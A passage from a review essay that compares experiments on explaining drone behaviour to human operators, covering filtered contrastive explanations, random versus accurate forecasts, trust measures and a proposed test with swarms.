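The adaptive filter with contrastive explanations scored significantly better than the fixed filter on all six questions about understanding, overload and detail, but not significantly better than the adaptive filter alone on any of them. The study therefore doesn't show that the contrastive wording helped. The fixed filter may have removed too much, since its users reported a lack of detail. Filtering reduced overload, but every group still found ten drones overwhelming on average.

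The last two rows are useful because they have right answers, though Mualla and colleagues report no significance tests for them. Even the best group missed about a third of the unexpected events. Counting events also tests perception more than understanding, because someone could count all 12 without knowing why any occurred. The contrastive explanations may have made the events easier to count simply by marking them as departures from a plan.

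People's sense of how well they understand a system can differ from how well they can predict its behavior. Mualla and colleagues describe an experiment by Madumal and colleagues with a learned program in a video game. One type of explanation made participants better at predicting what the program would do but did not significantly raise their ratings of their own understanding, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

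Mualla and colleagues also discuss a study with 17 participants and a recommendation program. It found no point at which an explanation became too long, and its results favoured giving people everything. Mualla and colleagues object that the participants never faced enough explanations to be overwhelmed. If so, the results are compatible, because full explanations may suit someone reading at leisure, including an investigator after a mission, even if they are too much for someone watching ten drones.

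### Accurate and random forecasts

Abioye and colleagues tested forecasts instead of explanations, but let people control a mission while using them. In three experiments with 60 people each, every participant ran a simulated delivery mission twice. They had to deliver 40 packages within six minutes on a budget of £2,000, using three to ten drones. They could add drones to finish sooner or remove them to save money.

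In one version, a mathematical model of the drones' movements and batteries forecast when the mission would finish and estimated how much time the operator would gain or lose by adding or removing a drone. Another version looked the same but displayed random forecasts, which always put the finish between 200 and 400 seconds away, even if only one package was left.

| Versions compared | Participants who finished in time, out of 60 | Average cost per delivery |
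|---|---|---|
| No forecast and accurate forecast | 29 and 46 | £52.85 and £52.83 |
| No forecast and random forecast | 25 and 46 | £51.46 and £54.40 |
| Random forecast and accurate forecast | 49 and 46 | £55.47 and £53.51 |

Random forecasts helped about as many people finish on time as accurate ones did. The random forecasts probably worked by making people worry about being late, since participants who saw them used more drones and spent more. In the direct comparison, the accurate forecast saved about £2 per delivery but did not make the mission significantly faster. Hardly anyone met both the deadline and the budget in any version, because the budget was too tight.

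The random forecasts acted like a placebo, and experiments on explanations need a similar control. If one group reads explanations and another sees a blank panel, the first group might do better only because the explanations remind them to look at the drones. A better comparison would give the second group explanations that sound equally plausible but cite irrelevant facts. If both groups then did equally well, the reasons given in the real explanations would not account for the improvement. Neither Agrawal and Cleland-Huang nor Mualla and colleagues included such a group.

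Only the versions with forecasts displayed the cost of adding or removing a drone, so the first two comparisons do not isolate the effect of the forecasts. The third comparison is unaffected. Abioye and colleagues suggest that the interface could also tell operators when they are using more drones than necessary. They have not tested whether this advice, or giving the reasons for it, would improve decisions.

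### Trust that rises or falls by itself

In the 90-person study of filtering, people who received contrastive explanations with the adaptive filter rated their understanding higher than those with the fixed filter did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust. Mualla and colleagues suspect that trust takes longer to develop than a single session of watching videos allows.

Operators' trust can also change without much change in their performance. In an earlier experiment, Abioye and colleagues gave swarm operators either high-quality data or data degraded by communication problems. The operators trusted the system more with the better data but performed about equally well with both. The forecasting study has no usable data on trust because the answers to its trust questionnaire were too inconsistent.

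In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2024), Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues asked ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals to supervise two simulated searches of about ten minutes each. In one search, a heatmap showed where a missing person was most likely to be, based on how lost people usually behave. Participants reported more trust and a lower workload with the heatmap.

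The heatmap did not explain the drones' behaviour, so this was a test of a display rather than an explanation. In both searches, the drones swept back and forth along a preset path. The professionals may have had good reason to prefer the heatmap, since it showed them which parts of the search needed most attention. But their trust in the system rose even though the drones searched in the same way, so a rise in trust is weak evidence that an operator will make better decisions.

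Ahlskog and colleagues also paused the searches to test participants' situation awareness, and participants answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly. They did worst on the questions meant to test comprehension, at 47 per cent. But several of these were about a battery level or the latest message, which were shown on the screen. A low score could mean that people had not looked there, so it is weak evidence of whether they understood what the drones were doing.

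### What the experiments measured

In the table, "speed" for the forecasting study means the time the whole mission took. None of the five experiments reports how long operators took to make each decision, which is the time a longer explanation would be most likely to increase.

| Experiment | Understanding | Trust | Speed | Correct intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Written descriptions and multiple-choice questions | Inferred from belief in false reports | Not measured | Only what experts said they would do |
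| Mualla and colleagues, 27 students | Self-ratings | No result reported | Not measured | Not possible |
| Mualla and colleagues, 90 people | Self-ratings and two estimates | Self-ratings | Not measured | Not possible |
| Abioye and colleagues | Not measured | Measured, but unreliable | Mission time | Drones used, cost and deliveries completed |
| Ahlskog and colleagues | Questions during pauses | Self-ratings | Not measured | Not measured |

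The clearest sign of a correct response to a drone's message comes from the mission with the mechanical failure. After a drone tried and failed to return home, the screen showed a blinking request for manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed it and said they would have taken over, though nobody actually took control of a drone. This shows that people respond to a clear alarm, but not that they would make the right choice after reading an explanation.

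Only the forecasting study measured what people did during a mission, and its drones always worked properly. The researchers had removed random failures to spare participants the stress of unexpectedly losing a drone, so operators never had to decide whether to stop a faulty one. Testing that decision would require a mission in which some explanations are false and the operator can act on them.

### No test with a swarm in the strict sense

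None of these five experiments used a swarm in the strict sense, although most of the papers use the word. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drones made their own decisions, but the on-screen explanations covered their responses to mist, a person or a fault, not to neighbouring drones. Mualla and colleagues' drones came closest, because nearby drones agreed which of them would collect a package, but each had an explicit task and a plan, and an assistant program had an overview of them all. In the forecasting study, a central program sent each free drone to the nearest delivery. The drones in the Swedish study followed a planned route.

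The explanations in these experiments were about individual drones, such as why one had slowed down or changed packages. None of the experiments tested an explanation of emergent behaviour. Their results on overload may also not apply to large swarms. A swarm of 200 robots could not send the operator a message from each one, so it would need a few explanations of the whole group. These would be quicker to read, but harder to check against a camera image.

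Researchers could use the two-site example to run such a test. Suppose all the robots gather at site A, and operators then learn that site B has become better. One group of operators would read only that the swarm has gathered at A. A second would read the true explanation, that the early robots happened to choose A and later ones followed their marks. A third would read a plausible but false explanation, that the robots had rated A more highly.

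The researchers would then ask all the operators where the swarm is likely to go in a new mission with no marks and two equal sites. They would also let the operators try to move the current swarm to B. Operators who understood the true explanation should predict that the new swarm could go to either site, and should remove the marks at A to move the current one. Those who believed the false explanation would probably predict A again, and might wait for the robots to detect that B had improved. The experiment could record how long each operator took and how much they trusted the swarm, separately from whether they chose the right action.
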